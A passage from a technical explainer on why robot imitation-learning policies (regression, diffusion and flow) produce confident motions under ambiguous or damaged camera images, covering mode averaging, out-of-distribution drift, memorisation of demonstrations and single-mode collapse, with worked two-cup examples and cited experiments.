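4. The program subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and, in the standard version, adds a little fresh noise.
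5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat at ever lower noise levels until a clean chunk remains, which the arm executes.

In the notation of Chi and colleagues, one repetition is

$$\mathbf{A}^{k-1} = \alpha\big(\mathbf{A}^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(\mathbf{O},\mathbf{A}^{k},k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\big)$$

Here **A** is the action chunk, **O** the encoded observation, *k* the number of repetitions left and ε_θ the network's noise prediction. The constants α and γ set the size of the step, and the last term is the fresh noise.

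The next table shows two runs for the smeared image, using the formula for the average and no fresh noise. At each step the noise level halves and the position moves halfway towards the current estimate. The last step moves the position all the way to the estimate.

| Noise level σ (cm) | Run 1: position | Run 1: estimated action | Run 2: position | Run 2: estimated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
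| 40 | 10.0 | 4.5 | −40.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 5.4 | −19.1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 7.8 | −9.8 | −5.1 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 10.0 | −7.5 | −9.9 |
| 0 | 10.0 | – | −9.9 | – |

Both runs begin with an estimate in the gap between the cups. As the noise falls, the small difference between the estimates grows until each run settles on a cup. The image is the same throughout, so the random starting point alone determines which cup the arm reaches for. With strong enough starting noise and small enough steps, 70% of runs would end at the right cup. But a single run outputs one clean motion, with no sign that another starting point would have led to the other cup.

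In the standard version, the fresh noise also lets a run cross from one side to the other. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only ten repetitions on the real robot, which together took a tenth of a second. Flow policies are similar. A network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, and the policy follows that direction in small steps. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes two VLAs that work this way, X-VLA and SmolVLA. SmolVLA produces a chunk of 50 actions in ten steps.

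A real generative policy can still land between the cups. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, it turns each starting point into one action, and neighbouring starting points give similar actions. Some starting points between those that lead left and those that lead right must therefore lead to the gap. If they form a band a tenth of a standard deviation wide in the two-cup example, about 3.5% of draws fall in it.

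Datres and colleagues call such bands bridge regions. They prove that a policy can cover many separate modes only if its output changes sharply between them or the bridges are wide. In their tests of a flow policy, the bridges were negligible on the tasks with two and four routes, and the policy succeeded in at least 99% of attempts. On the two tasks with 16 routes, roughly half of the starting points between one route and another gave invalid paths, and the policy succeeded in 47% and 41% of attempts.

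Pearce and colleagues also saw their diffusion model produce a few stray actions, and proposed drawing several actions and keeping the one in the densest cluster. For the two cups, this would usually be the right cup, so the policy would look even more decisive. In their tests, guidance, a method for making image generators follow a prompt more closely, instead made rarer actions more frequent. Neither method lets the policy report when its sampled actions differ.

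### How chunks keep the arm on one side

A policy that draws a new action at every step can switch sides at every step. Suppose both sides are equally likely, the reach takes 32 steps and each draw is independent of the earlier ones. The chance that all 32 draws choose the same side is about one in two billion. With chunks of eight actions, the policy draws only four times, but all four draws agree only 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴). Even with odds of 70 to 30, they agree only about 25% of the time. Otherwise, the arm turns around at least once. Chi and colleagues describe the result as jittery motion that alternates between two valid paths.

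Real policies seldom waver this much, because each new observation shows where the arm has gone. At ten actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.8 seconds, long enough for the arm to move several centimetres to the left. Nearly all recordings with the arm there show it reaching for the left cup, so the next draw will almost certainly go left as well. The smear doesn't prevent this, because the joint sensors also report the arm's position. The first random draw therefore influences all the later ones, and the reach looks steady and purposeful even though that draw contained no information about which cup the instruction meant.

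The first chunk matters most because it has to move the arm far enough from the centre for the next observation to favour one side. A longer chunk makes this more likely but also delays the arm's response if someone wipes the lens. At 20 actions a second, an arm would take 2.5 seconds to execute all 50 actions in a SmolVLA chunk. Gao and colleagues say that one difficulty of real-time control is deciding when new observations should replace an earlier action sequence.

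### The experiments behind this view

The view that the training objective is to blame became widespread through a series of experiments in which policies that could represent several actions outperformed regression. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) reported an early and influential one. Its network scores actions rather than outputting one directly. It gives each combination of image and action a score called an energy, and the program searches for the action with the lowest energy. Training lowers the energy of demonstrated actions and raises that of others. With the two cups, this policy would reach for the right cup every time, since the energy is lowest where demonstrated actions are densest.

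In the hardest precision test, a real robot used only camera images to push a block into a slot with 1 mm of clearance. The energy-based policy scored 83.3%, while a policy trained with squared error scored 6.7%. Each score is an average over 60 trials, 20 for each of three trained networks, with half credit for a partial insertion. The gap is much too large to be due to chance.

This gap is weaker evidence for mode averaging than it may seem. Florence and colleagues attribute it to the abrupt changes of action that the task requires, since the robot has to nudge the block just far enough. An ordinary regression network changes its output gradually as the image changes, so it produces intermediate actions where the demonstrator switched from one action to another. That can happen even if every image has only one correct action. Two other tasks in the same paper also weaken the case for mode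 averaging. When the robot had to push a red block and then a green one into assigned slots, the energy-based policy scored 85% and regression 35%. When either order and either slot was allowed, which made more actions valid, the scores were 88% and 55%. The gap was smaller, although the second task also had about four times as many demonstrations.

Policies that can represent several actions did not always do better than regression. In a simulated pushing task with images, Florence and colleagues also tested a mixture of Gaussians, which succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 87% for regression and 100% for the energy-based policy.

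*ABC* (2022) isolated the averaging more cleanly by combining demonstrations for two navigation targets into one dataset. The behaviour-cloned policy predicted an action close to zero, the mean of the two directions, and earned no meaningful reward.

The best-known demonstration is the left-or-right choice in Chi and colleagues' block-pushing task, where their policy used both sides but kept to one within each attempt. From the same starting position, the energy-based policy and LSTM-GMM, the recurrent network with a mixture of Gaussians, favoured one side, while a Behavior Transformer used both but failed to stick to either. All four policies could represent several actions in principle, so the test showed that representing several options and committing to one are separate abilities. The test covered a single starting position and the best saved version of each policy.

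On the real block-pushing task, the diffusion policy reached 95%, the best version of LSTM-GMM 20%, and the best energy-based policy 0%. A simulated task shows that the network architecture mattered as well as the loss. The robot had to push two blocks into two squares, and the scripted demonstrator chose the order at random. A diffusion policy built on a transformer pushed both blocks into place in 94% of attempts, while one with the same objective but a convolutional network did so in 11%.

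*Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) makes a closer comparison between three policies with the same image encoder: one trained with squared error, one with diffusion, and a hybrid that added a squared-error loss to diffusion during training but used only diffusion when running. The first test was Claw, a task designed by Pearce and colleagues. The policy sees an image of one or more toys and must pick a point on any of them, and the error is the distance from that point to the nearest toy. The other two tests took place in simulated towns, one that the policies had trained on and one that they had never seen. In each town, the policy drove a car through several junctions without a planned route until it broke a rule or crashed.

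| Test | Squared error | Diffusion | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw: average error (lower is better) | 4.02 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| First town: average distance driven, in simulator units | 124.9 | 51.9 | 304.7 |
| Second town: average distance driven, in simulator units | 70.6 | 165.7 | 384.0 |

The Claw results fit the averaging explanation well. Regression's errors came from picking spots where there was no toy, not from a lack of variety, since a policy that always picked the same toy would have no error.

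In the first town, though, regression drove more than twice as far as plain diffusion. It followed the same path on every attempt, while the diffusion policy varied widely and often failed early. The hybrid did best in both towns. Since it drove by diffusion alone, the squared-error loss must have helped during training, and Machado and Antonelo think it did so by improving what the encoder learned from the images. They trained only one or two networks per method and reported the best saved versions, so the exact ratios may not replicate. Even so, the ranking in the first town is hard to explain if averaging is the main weakness of regression.

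Kim and colleagues found something similar in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. The version they trained with absolute error and the version they trained with diffusion had comparable success rates, which is one reason researchers now dispute how often robot policies face several valid actions.

The arithmetic holds when demonstrations for the same image disagree. It explains why a regression policy can reach for an empty spot and why a generative one can reach confidently for the wrong cup. But the average penalty covers only images in the training data. If no recording was made through a smeared lens, smeared images contribute nothing to the loss, and the mean, the median and the 70-to-30 split are undefined for them. The policy's output then depends on how the network generalizes from clean images.

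## The case that unfamiliar images trigger familiar motions

A smeared image is out-of-distribution for a policy trained only on clean images, meaning it is unlike the training data. The third explanation for definite motion is that networks respond to such inputs by reusing what they learned from familiar ones. The output may be close to the average of the recorded actions or a near-copy of one recorded motion.

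### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Many researchers expected neural networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and to give wrong answers with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs of their networks became more alike and approached a fixed value. This value was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output *f* that minimises the average training loss when the network ignores its input:

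$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

The *y*ᵢ are the *N* correct answers in the training data, and ℒ is the loss. With squared error, the optimal constant solution is the mean of those answers. With cross-entropy, it is the overall frequency of each answer, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of object would give each kind a 10% probability. A network that predicts a Gaussian would output the overall mean and a large width.

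Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. They tested the networks on less familiar material, such as noisy photographs, sketches, blurred faces and skin lesions from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A test set scored 0.5 if the classifier could only guess and 1 if it was always right. The higher the score, the closer the networks' outputs came to the optimal constant solution. This held for three training objectives.

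The evidence is weaker for transformers, the type of network VLAs are built on. All the image networks were convolutional, and the only transformer processed the reviews. In that test, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. A classifier's probabilities tend to be less extreme on its mistakes anyway, so this selection may account for part of the drift.

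### Why the biases take over

The drift arises from the way each layer of a network combines its input with fixed numbers. A layer computes

$$W\phi(x)+b$$

where φ(*x*) stands for the features that earlier layers extracted from the image *x*, *W* for the learned weights, and *b* for the biases, which are learned numbers that stay the same for every input. The features of training images vary mainly in a few directions, and training aligns the weights with those directions. The features of an unfamiliar image point partly elsewhere, so the product *W*φ(*x*) is smaller, and it shrinks further in later layers. The biases don't shrink, so they come to dominate the output.

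Kang and colleagues observed both halves of this process. When they rotated images of handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, *W*φ(*x*) shrank in the later layers. They also calculated that if the features in a late layer were zero, a network's output would be close to the optimal constant solution. Normalisation layers, which rescale a network's features, didn't remove the effect. Their mathematical analysis covers only a simplified type of network, in which the bias matches the optimal constant solution only if the hardest training examples have the same mix of answers as the whole dataset.

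The two-cup example shows how this could affect a regression policy. This time every recording has a clean image, and the correct cup was on the right in 70% of them. Suppose a simplified network outputs the sum of a 4 cm bias and a feature term, which is +6 cm if the image shows that the right cup is correct and −14 cm if it shows the left. On clean images, the policy correctly outputs +10 or −10 cm. If a smear halves the feature term, the outputs become +7 and −3 cm. If only a tenth of the term remains, they become +4.6 and +2.6 cm. With no features left, the arm reaches 4 cm to the right of centre whichever cup is correct. Squared error produces this same empty spot for an ambiguous image, although none of these recordings was ambiguous.

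### Image damage that doesn't cause the drift

Some unfamiliar inputs push outputs away from the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues found this with adversarial inputs, which were images of digits altered by small amounts calculated to mislead the network. These images produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and the outputs moved further from the constant solution.

An exception more relevant to cameras came from a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, as expected, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If robot policies behave similarly, a smeared lens could weaken a policy's response to the image, while a faulty sensor could strengthen it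 if its noise resembled something in the training images.

Robot policies differ in which kinds of disturbance affect them most. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated test of policies in changing scenes, found that X-VLA's success fell most when the camera moved, while that of two other policies, Fast-WAM and DiT4DiT, fell most under sensor noise. But success rates alone aren't enough to tell which policies drifted towards a constant output.

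### When the constant favours abstaining

Whether the drift makes a system cautious depends on its optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a program could either name the object in a photograph or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4 points, and abstaining scored 0. If an answer is right with probability *p*, its average score is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-4)=5p-4$$

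which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. With these payoffs, a robot that had a 70% chance of choosing the correct cup should ask for help, since reaching would score −0.5 on average.

One program predicted the reward for each option and chose the highest. With ten equally common classes, naming a class without looking at the image is right one time in ten, for an average reward of 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5. The optimal constant solution is therefore to predict −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. On a familiar photograph, the predicted reward for the correct class is close to 1. If an unfamiliar photograph moves every prediction a fraction *w* of the way to its constant, the prediction for the correct class becomes 1 − 4.5*w*, which is below the 0 for abstaining once *w* exceeds 22%. A fairly small drift therefore makes the program abstain, even though its training data contained no damaged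 images.

The other program was a standard classifier, trained with cross-entropy to output the correct class. Abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data, so the best constant prediction, which ignores the image, gives abstaining a probability of zero. As the photographs became noisier, the classifier's probabilities spread out, but it still output the most probable object.

Across four datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the classifier almost never abstained. The two scored about the same on familiar images, but the reward predictor scored much higher on unfamiliar ones, fairly close to an idealised program that Kang and colleagues had calibrated on the unfamiliar images.

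A behaviour-cloned policy resembles the classifier because it learns to reproduce correct actions, which almost never include abstaining. Replacing it with a reward predictor might not help if the training data stayed the same. A photograph's label determines the reward for all ten classes, including the nine wrong ones, but a robot demonstration shows only what happened after the action the operator chose, and developers often discard the failures. A reward predictor trained only on successful reaches would have an optimal constant solution of +1 for reaching, so an unfamiliar image would push it towards acting. To make it drift towards abstaining, developers would have to record failures as well.

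### What the drift would mean for a robot

Kang and colleagues didn't test robots and left imitation learning to future work, so applying their finding to robot policies is an inference. The table shows what each objective would lead a policy to do if the features of a damaged image disappeared completely and the policy had no other information about the scene.

| Training objective | Best output without the image | Resulting motion |
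|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean of all recorded actions | Slow movement if actions are displacements, because opposite ones cancel; movement to an average pose if they are positions |
| Absolute error | Median of each number in the recorded actions | Often similar, but closer to the most common actions |
| Cross-entropy | Overall frequency of each value | A common recorded action, or a random one |
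| Diffusion or flow | Distribution of all recorded action chunks | A complete motion from one recording, chosen at random |

The last row differs because a diffusion or flow network also receives a noisy action chunk. If only the image's contribution fades, the network can still turn the noise into a well-formed motion, but that motion no longer depends on where the cup is. A regression policy that outputs displacements might nearly stop, which would look like caution but would happen only because the recorded movements averaged out to almost zero.

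A real robot's joint readings usually stay accurate when a camera fails. The policy would then fall back on the average of the actions recorded with the arm in a similar pose, or on a random one of them, so the timing of a fault should matter. *LIBERO-MAX* found that it does. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of 1,000 cases with the original camera view. After a mild camera shift, it succeeded in 36.0% if the shift came before the first image and in 51.7% if it came partway through the task. Part of this difference arises because the policy had already made progress before the later shift.

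### Thirty cups and a picture of a cat

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that diffusion policies fall back on a single recorded motion instead of an average. Developers typically train these policies on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, although the networks often have more than 100 million parameters. Developers also keep training long after the loss on held-out demonstrations has started to rise, which is usually a sign of overfitting. The paper argues that such a policy works like a lookup table, in effect finding the training image most similar to the current one and outputting the motion recorded with it.

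To test this, they trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup with a real robot arm, using images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The training data had one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, so it never included different ways of grasping a cup in the same position. The positions covered the workspace evenly except for an empty square in the middle.

He and colleagues measured copying with a similarity score:

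$$S=1-\frac{d(\tau,\tau_1)}{d(\tau_1,\tau_2)}$$

Here τ is the policy's motion, τ₁ the closest demonstration and τ₂ the second closest, and *d* is the average distance between matching points on two motions. An exact copy scores 1, and a motion halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5. If the demonstrations were 6 cm apart, a motion 0.3 cm from the closest would score 0.95. A motion with a high score can therefore still include small adjustments, some of which could matter in a precise task.

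The next table compares the results with what He and colleagues would have expected from a policy that had learned to generalise.

| Test | Expected from a policy that generalises | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cup between training positions | A motion between the demonstrated ones | Near-copy of one of the nearest demonstrations |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Some blending, with errors in the middle | Near-copies of demonstrations |
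| Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view | Gradually worse motions | Near-copies of demonstrations |
| Added objects, changed lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog | Increasingly erratic motions | Near-copies, concentrated on one or two demonstrations |

In the most striking case, the animal pictures replaced only the fixed camera's image. The cup stood at one of its training positions, so the wrist camera could still supply useful information. He and colleagues also report that the policy picked the right demonstration in five of seven unfamiliar scenes and a wrong one in the other two. The similarity score doesn't distinguish these outcomes, because it measures how closely a motion matches a demonstration, not whether the motion suits the scene.

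Two further results support the lookup account. In a separate training run, He and colleagues held out a third of the data and found that the held-out loss was lowest at around step 650. At that point the policy still couldn't reproduce its training motions accurately, so it had to overfit before it could do the task. They also built a lookup table that compares images through a trained encoder, plays back the stored motion, and can flag an image that is too far from all the stored ones. With the cup at familiar positions, the lookup table grasped it every time, as the diffusion policy did.

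### How far the copying extends

All this evidence comes from one task, 30 demonstrations and one policy architecture. He and colleagues think that diffusion policies may begin to generalise when trained on much larger datasets. According to *PAC-DP* (2026), studies of image generators have linked memorisation to limited data, large networks and long training, but researchers still understand little about memorisation in diffusion policies. The experiment by He and colleagues had these features.

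Copying may also depend on how densely the training data cover a particular case. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that one model can copy isolated training examples while blending neighbouring ones in dense regions. As the dataset grows, copying disappears first where examples are dense and last where they are sparse. That work didn't involve robots, but if it carries over, a policy trained on thousands of grasps might blend demonstrations for common cup positions and still copy a single one when the cup is in an unusual place.

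Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Much Ado About Noising* that lookup might explain success on simple tasks but not on Tool-Hang, a harder simulated task that requires very precise insertion. Their best success rate on it with a policy based on the nearest training examples was 12%, while flow policies averaged between 54% and 75%, depending on the architecture.

Their comparison doesn't rule out every kind of lookup, because the lookup policy blended the actions of its five nearest neighbours instead of copying one, and a blend can be useless for a precise insertion. Success also depends on how a policy measures similarity. In He and colleagues' cup task, a lookup table that compared raw pixels succeeded in 63.3% of attempts, compared with 100% for one that used a trained encoder.

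Copying short action chunks is also different from replaying a whole training demonstration. *AIRoA-0* (2026) shows a robot policy sorting coloured parts into bins. While the arm was lowering a green part, someone pushed the row of bins aside, leaving the red bin under the gripper. The arm moved over to the green bin and dropped the part there. No training recording showed such a disturbance, so the robot wasn't replaying a recording from start to finish. It could still have been recalling one short motion after another, each suited to the latest image. He and colleagues argue that diffusion policies can likewise react to changes without inventing new motions.

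### Plausible actions in unfamiliar states

A policy doesn't have to copy a demonstration exactly to produce a motion that looks right. Pan and colleagues measured a looser property, which they call manifold adherence: how close an action stays to the kinds of action an expert takes in similar situations. They added small random errors to the expert's actions in Tool-Hang, ran the simulator forward, and so reached states slightly off the expert's path. For each one they found the most similar states in the training data and collected the expert's actions there in a matrix *A*. They then measured how far the policy's action *a* was from the closest combination of those actions:

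$$\min_c\,\lVert a-Ac\rVert_2$$

Flow policies stayed closer to the expert's actions than regression policies did, although the two had similar errors on held-out expert data. A simple two-step policy trained with squared error also stayed close if its training included noise between the steps, but a one-step policy with noise did not. Pan and colleagues therefore credit the repeated refinement of the action, but they know of no mechanism that explains why it works better than regression. In their samples from the block-pushing task, a flow policy with few refinement steps ran straight into the T-shaped block, while one with more steps went around it.

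The measure cannot distinguish an average of expert actions from a copy of one, because it allows any combination of them. If one expert reaches for the left cup and another for the right, an action aimed midway between the cups has zero error and counts as perfectly plausible.

The policies in this test also received exact positions instead of images, so their information was correct and only the situation was unusual. With a smeared lens, the arm may be in an ordinary position while the policy has poor information about the cups. It is still unknown whether flow policies also produce more plausible motions than regression when the camera image is damaged.

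### How a plausible motion hides a perception error

When an operator recorded a reach for a cup, the arm slowed at the right moment and closed its gripper at the right height because the operator could see the cup. A policy that copies this motion slows the arm and closes the gripper in the same way even if it has misjudged where the cup is now. The reach would look competent until the gripper missed the cup.

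The quality of the motion is therefore weak evidence of whether the policy has interpreted the image correctly. Suppose a reach looks smooth in 95% of attempts when the policy has located the cup and in 90% when it hasn't. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, seeing a smooth reach raises the probability that the policy has located the cup from 50% to only about 51%. A regression policy that drifted towards an average would give some warning, because its arm might slow down or head for a spot where there is nothing to grasp.

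*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) recorded this kind of error in a simulator, where a VLA had learned to pick up salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the testers removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for where it usually sat and made the grasping motion. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm followed almost the same path as before. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes this to a memorised motion that the visual scene triggers. The images were clear, so the result doesn't show what happens when the image itself is poor.

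Training a policy to withstand image damage could make such errors harder to spot. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested VLAs under 17 disturbances, six of which affected the camera image, including motion blur, dead pixels and random noise. They trained policies to output the same action for the clean and the damaged image, and used similar training against errors in the actions. This raised the average success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, by 12.6 percentage points across all 17 disturbances.

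This training assumes that the damage doesn't change which action is correct. That is reasonable if a few dead pixels leave the cup in plain view. But if a smear hides which of two cups is correct, the training image no longer contains the information that determined the action. The policy then learns to reach as firmly as it would with a clean lens, and loses any slowing that might have warned an onlooker.

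### Telling an average from a copy

Few published tests record enough about the motion to show which fallback a policy used. Guo and colleagues mainly compare success rates, which would be equally low for an arm that reached for an average position and one that copied the wrong demonstration. Suh and colleagues found that π0.5's movement commands shrank when the scene camera's image was black but hardly at all when it was frozen, which fits a drift towards an average. A black frame is unlike any training image, whereas a frozen one looks ordinary and is only out of date, so its features should not weaken. But a policy that copied a slower part of a demonstration would also produce smaller commands.

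The cup layout used by He and colleagues would suit an experiment that separates the two. Because the training positions surround an empty square, the average of the 30 reaches should end in or near that square, where no demonstration ended. An experimenter could train a regression policy and a diffusion policy on these demonstrations, using the same image encoder and no joint readings as input, and start every trial from the same pose. The experimenter would then degrade the images from both cameras with blur, occlusion or a black frame, in steps from mild to complete. At each step, the experimenter would record the regression policy's motion and 50 samples from the diffusion policy, and compare them all with the average reach and with each demonstration.

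| Fallback | Effect of increasing damage | Similarity score at full damage | Demonstrations matched by 50 diffusion samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average motion | Reaches slide towards the empty square, wherever the cup is | Well below 1 | None |
| One recalled motion | Reaches stay on one demonstration or jump to another | Near 1 | One or two |
| Random draw from all recordings | Reaches spread over more and more demonstrations | Near 1 | About 24 |

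The last figure assumes that all 30 demonstrations are equally likely, which gives an average of 30 × (1 − (29/30)⁵⁰) different ones in 50 draws. The regression policy can't show a random draw because it has a single output. It might drift towards the average while the diffusion policy copied a demonstration, and each account would then be right for one type of policy. In He and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar images, the motions concentrated on one or two demonstrations, which suggests that diffusion policies recall demonstrations. However, at least one camera often still showed something useful in those tests.

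The experiment would also have to vary the number of demonstrations, because copying that disappeared with 300 cup positions would be little evidence of copying in large VLAs. Suh and colleagues have a suitable set-up for testing one large VLA, π0.5. They trained two versions of it, one with joint readings and one without, on 100 clean demonstrations of a real arm placing a black block in a bowl. They then blacked out or froze either the scene camera or the wrist camera, while an operator noted whether the arm dropped the block or touched other objects. Comparing each motion with the demonstrations would show whether the joint readings keep the arm on a familiar path after a camera fails. This test would need more than their ten trials per condition, since an event that never occurs in ten trials could still have a true rate of up to 28% (the upper end of a 95% interval). It would also need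 repeated samples from the policy for the same image, to show which other motions it could have produced.

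## Do trained policies really keep several options open?

A generative policy that has learned every demonstrated action for an image would produce some samples that go to the left smeared cup and others that go to the right. An engineer could compare the samples and see that the image is ambiguous. If the policy has learned only one action for that image, all its samples go to the same cup, and their narrow distribution doesn't show the ambiguity.

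Pan and colleagues find that trained policies usually hold one option per image, and that generative policies succeed for a reason other than keeping several. Many researchers assume that generative policies do keep several options, partly because Chi and colleagues saw their policy use both sides of the block in a block-pushing test. Gao and colleagues still describe generative designs as modelling the full distribution of actions, and *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) relies on the "inherent action trajectory diversity" of flow-based VLAs to search for better behaviour.

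### Regression and flow with the same network

Pan and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured generative policies by giving them better networks. So they built regression policies from the same networks as their flow policies, fixing the noise input at zero and training the network to output the action directly. They compared the two on 28 simulated benchmarks, with inputs ranging from exact positions to camera images with instructions.

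When each method used its best network, flow led regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, all of which require high precision. Block pushing, the standard example of a task with several valid routes, was not among them. Flow scored 0.98 and regression 0.95 with exact positions as input, and 0.92 and 0.90 with images. Choosing the best network favors regression slightly. With one of the transformers, flow scored 0.92 and regression 0.83 with images.

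Similar scores don't show what the policies learned, since regression could also do well if ambiguous moments were rare. Pan and colleagues therefore looked for such moments. In block pushing, they placed the arm on the symmetry axis of the T-shaped block, where going left or right is equally good. In a simulated kitchen, they used the start of the task, when any of several jobs could come first. In Tool-Hang, the precise insertion task, they used the moment before contact, when operators had paused for varying lengths of time. They then held the observation fixed and sampled many actions from different starting noise.

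The samples formed a single cluster in all three tasks. In block pushing, every sampled path went to the same side. The block-pushing result is the clearest because the other two rely on plots that reduce many dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

Another test replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If a policy sends 70% of its samples to the right cup and 30% to the left, that mean lies about 4 cm right of centre, give or take 1 cm, so the arm misses both cups. A policy that keeps several options open should therefore score much worse with averaging. The table shows the scores with the starting noise set to zero, with random noise, and with the mean of 64 samples.

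| How the policy chose its action | Block pushing (Push-T) | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean of 64 samples | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Averaging lowered scores by at most four points. But these scores cover whole attempts, and a policy may recover from one bad average. An averaged push could move the arm slightly off the symmetry axis, so that the next observation favours one side. The averaging test is therefore weaker evidence than the clusters, which come from the ambiguous moments.

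Pan and colleagues also tried to remove the ambiguity from the training data. They ran a trained flow policy with zero noise, so that it always chose the same action for the same observation, and recorded its successful attempts as new demonstrations. After training on human recordings, flow had succeeded in 78% of attempts and regression in 58%. After training on the new recordings, flow succeeded in 72% and regression in 64%. Flow still did better, so conflicting demonstrations can't be the whole reason for its advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, and Pan and colleagues accept that hidden variety in the human recordings may have contributed to flow's advantage. The new recordings may also have differed in other ways, such as smoothness.

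### Matching flow with a single option

If flow policies don't succeed by keeping several options, a policy that never samples should be able to match them. Pan and colleagues built one, which they call the minimal iterative policy. It uses squared error and computes each action in two steps. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \pi(o,0,0)-a\rVert^2+\lVert \pi(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\rVert^2\Big]$$

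where *o* is the observation, *a* the demonstrated action and *z* Gaussian noise. The last input tells the network which step it is computing. In the first step, the network predicts the action from the observation alone. In the second, it learns to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy. When the robot runs, the network makes a first guess, multiplies it by 0.9 and feeds it back in for correction. There is no random draw at any point.

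On Tool-Hang, the two-step policy succeeded in 80% of attempts, about as often as flow. Without the training noise, or with noise but only one step, success fell to 54%. When π0 was fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with instructions, average success across four groups of tasks was 90.6% with regression, 92.5% with flow and 92.7% with the two-step policy.

The two cups show how such a policy commits. With the 70-to-30 recordings, the first guess is 4 cm right of centre. The second step treats this as a noisy copy of a demonstrated action, and the right cup is by far the more likely original. An ideal two-step policy therefore reaches for the right cup every time. It avoids the gap between the cups, as a flow policy does, but no amount of sampling would reveal the other 30%. (With exactly even odds, the first guess would be in the middle and the second step would have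 no reason to leave it.)

### One action per image

Pan and colleagues attribute the single clusters to how sparsely the recordings cover the space of possible images. Placing just two points along each dimension of a *d*-dimensional space takes 2^*d* points. That is over a million points for 20 dimensions, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions, so two recordings almost never contain the same image. An operator may go left around the block in one recording and right in another, but the block will be at a slightly different angle each time. A network can fit both recordings by learning one action for each image and switching sharply between left and right.

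The kitchen task supports this account. Its 566 human recordings show people doing four jobs in various orders. Across 1,000 attempts per method, regression completed the jobs in about as many different orders as flow did, even though a regression policy always outputs the same action for the same observation. The variety in order must have come from differences between the scenes, and random noise in the policy wasn't needed to produce it.

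If this is right, a tiny change in the image could change the direction of the reach. With the two smeared cups, a passing shadow might make the image resemble a recording of a reach to the left instead of one to the right. All samples would go right before the shadow and left after it, so the policy would look certain both times. This is an inference from the account, and Pan and colleagues didn't test it by altering images. In the nearest test, He and colleagues slid a cup slowly across a region without demonstrations, and their policy kept producing near-copies of single recordings, but the cup really moved. He and colleagues also suggest that the apparent variety of diffusion policies comes from slight randomness in which recording the policy retrieves.

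One measurement suggests that flips are less likely on some tasks than the account implies. Pan and colleagues nudged the simulated robot at 100 ambiguous states and divided the resulting change in the policy's next action by the size of the nudge. In the kitchen, the ratio was 12.4 for the flow policy and 14.1 for the regression policy, which fits sharp flips. In block pushing from images, it was only 0.20 for flow and 0.55 for regression. The flow policy was less sensitive than the regression policy on every task, so the refinement steps don't seem to make its flips sharper. But slightly larger nudges might have crossed a boundary that these missed.

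### Collapse despite balanced recordings

Sparse data may not be the only reason policies use a single option. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, started the T-shaped block half a turn from its target, so that the robot could rotate it clockwise or anticlockwise. They mirrored the demonstrations and balanced the two directions in every training batch. Even so, ten ordinary diffusion policies rotated the block in their dominant direction in 97.6% of attempts on average, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The dominant direction varied between training runs, so the geometry of the task didn't determine it.

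This seems to contradict the test by Chi and colleagues, whose policy used both sides about equally. Part of the difference may come from when training stopped, since Zhang and colleagues found their policies concentrated on fewer options as training went on.

They also checked whether the diffusion method was the cause. They used the recorded actions for that one starting observation to calculate what a perfect noise-removing network would output. From 256 starting points, the perfect network reproduced 174 different recorded action chunks, split about evenly between the two directions. The trained networks reproduced 2.6 on average. The recordings and the sampling procedure therefore allowed both options, but the trained networks failed to learn them.

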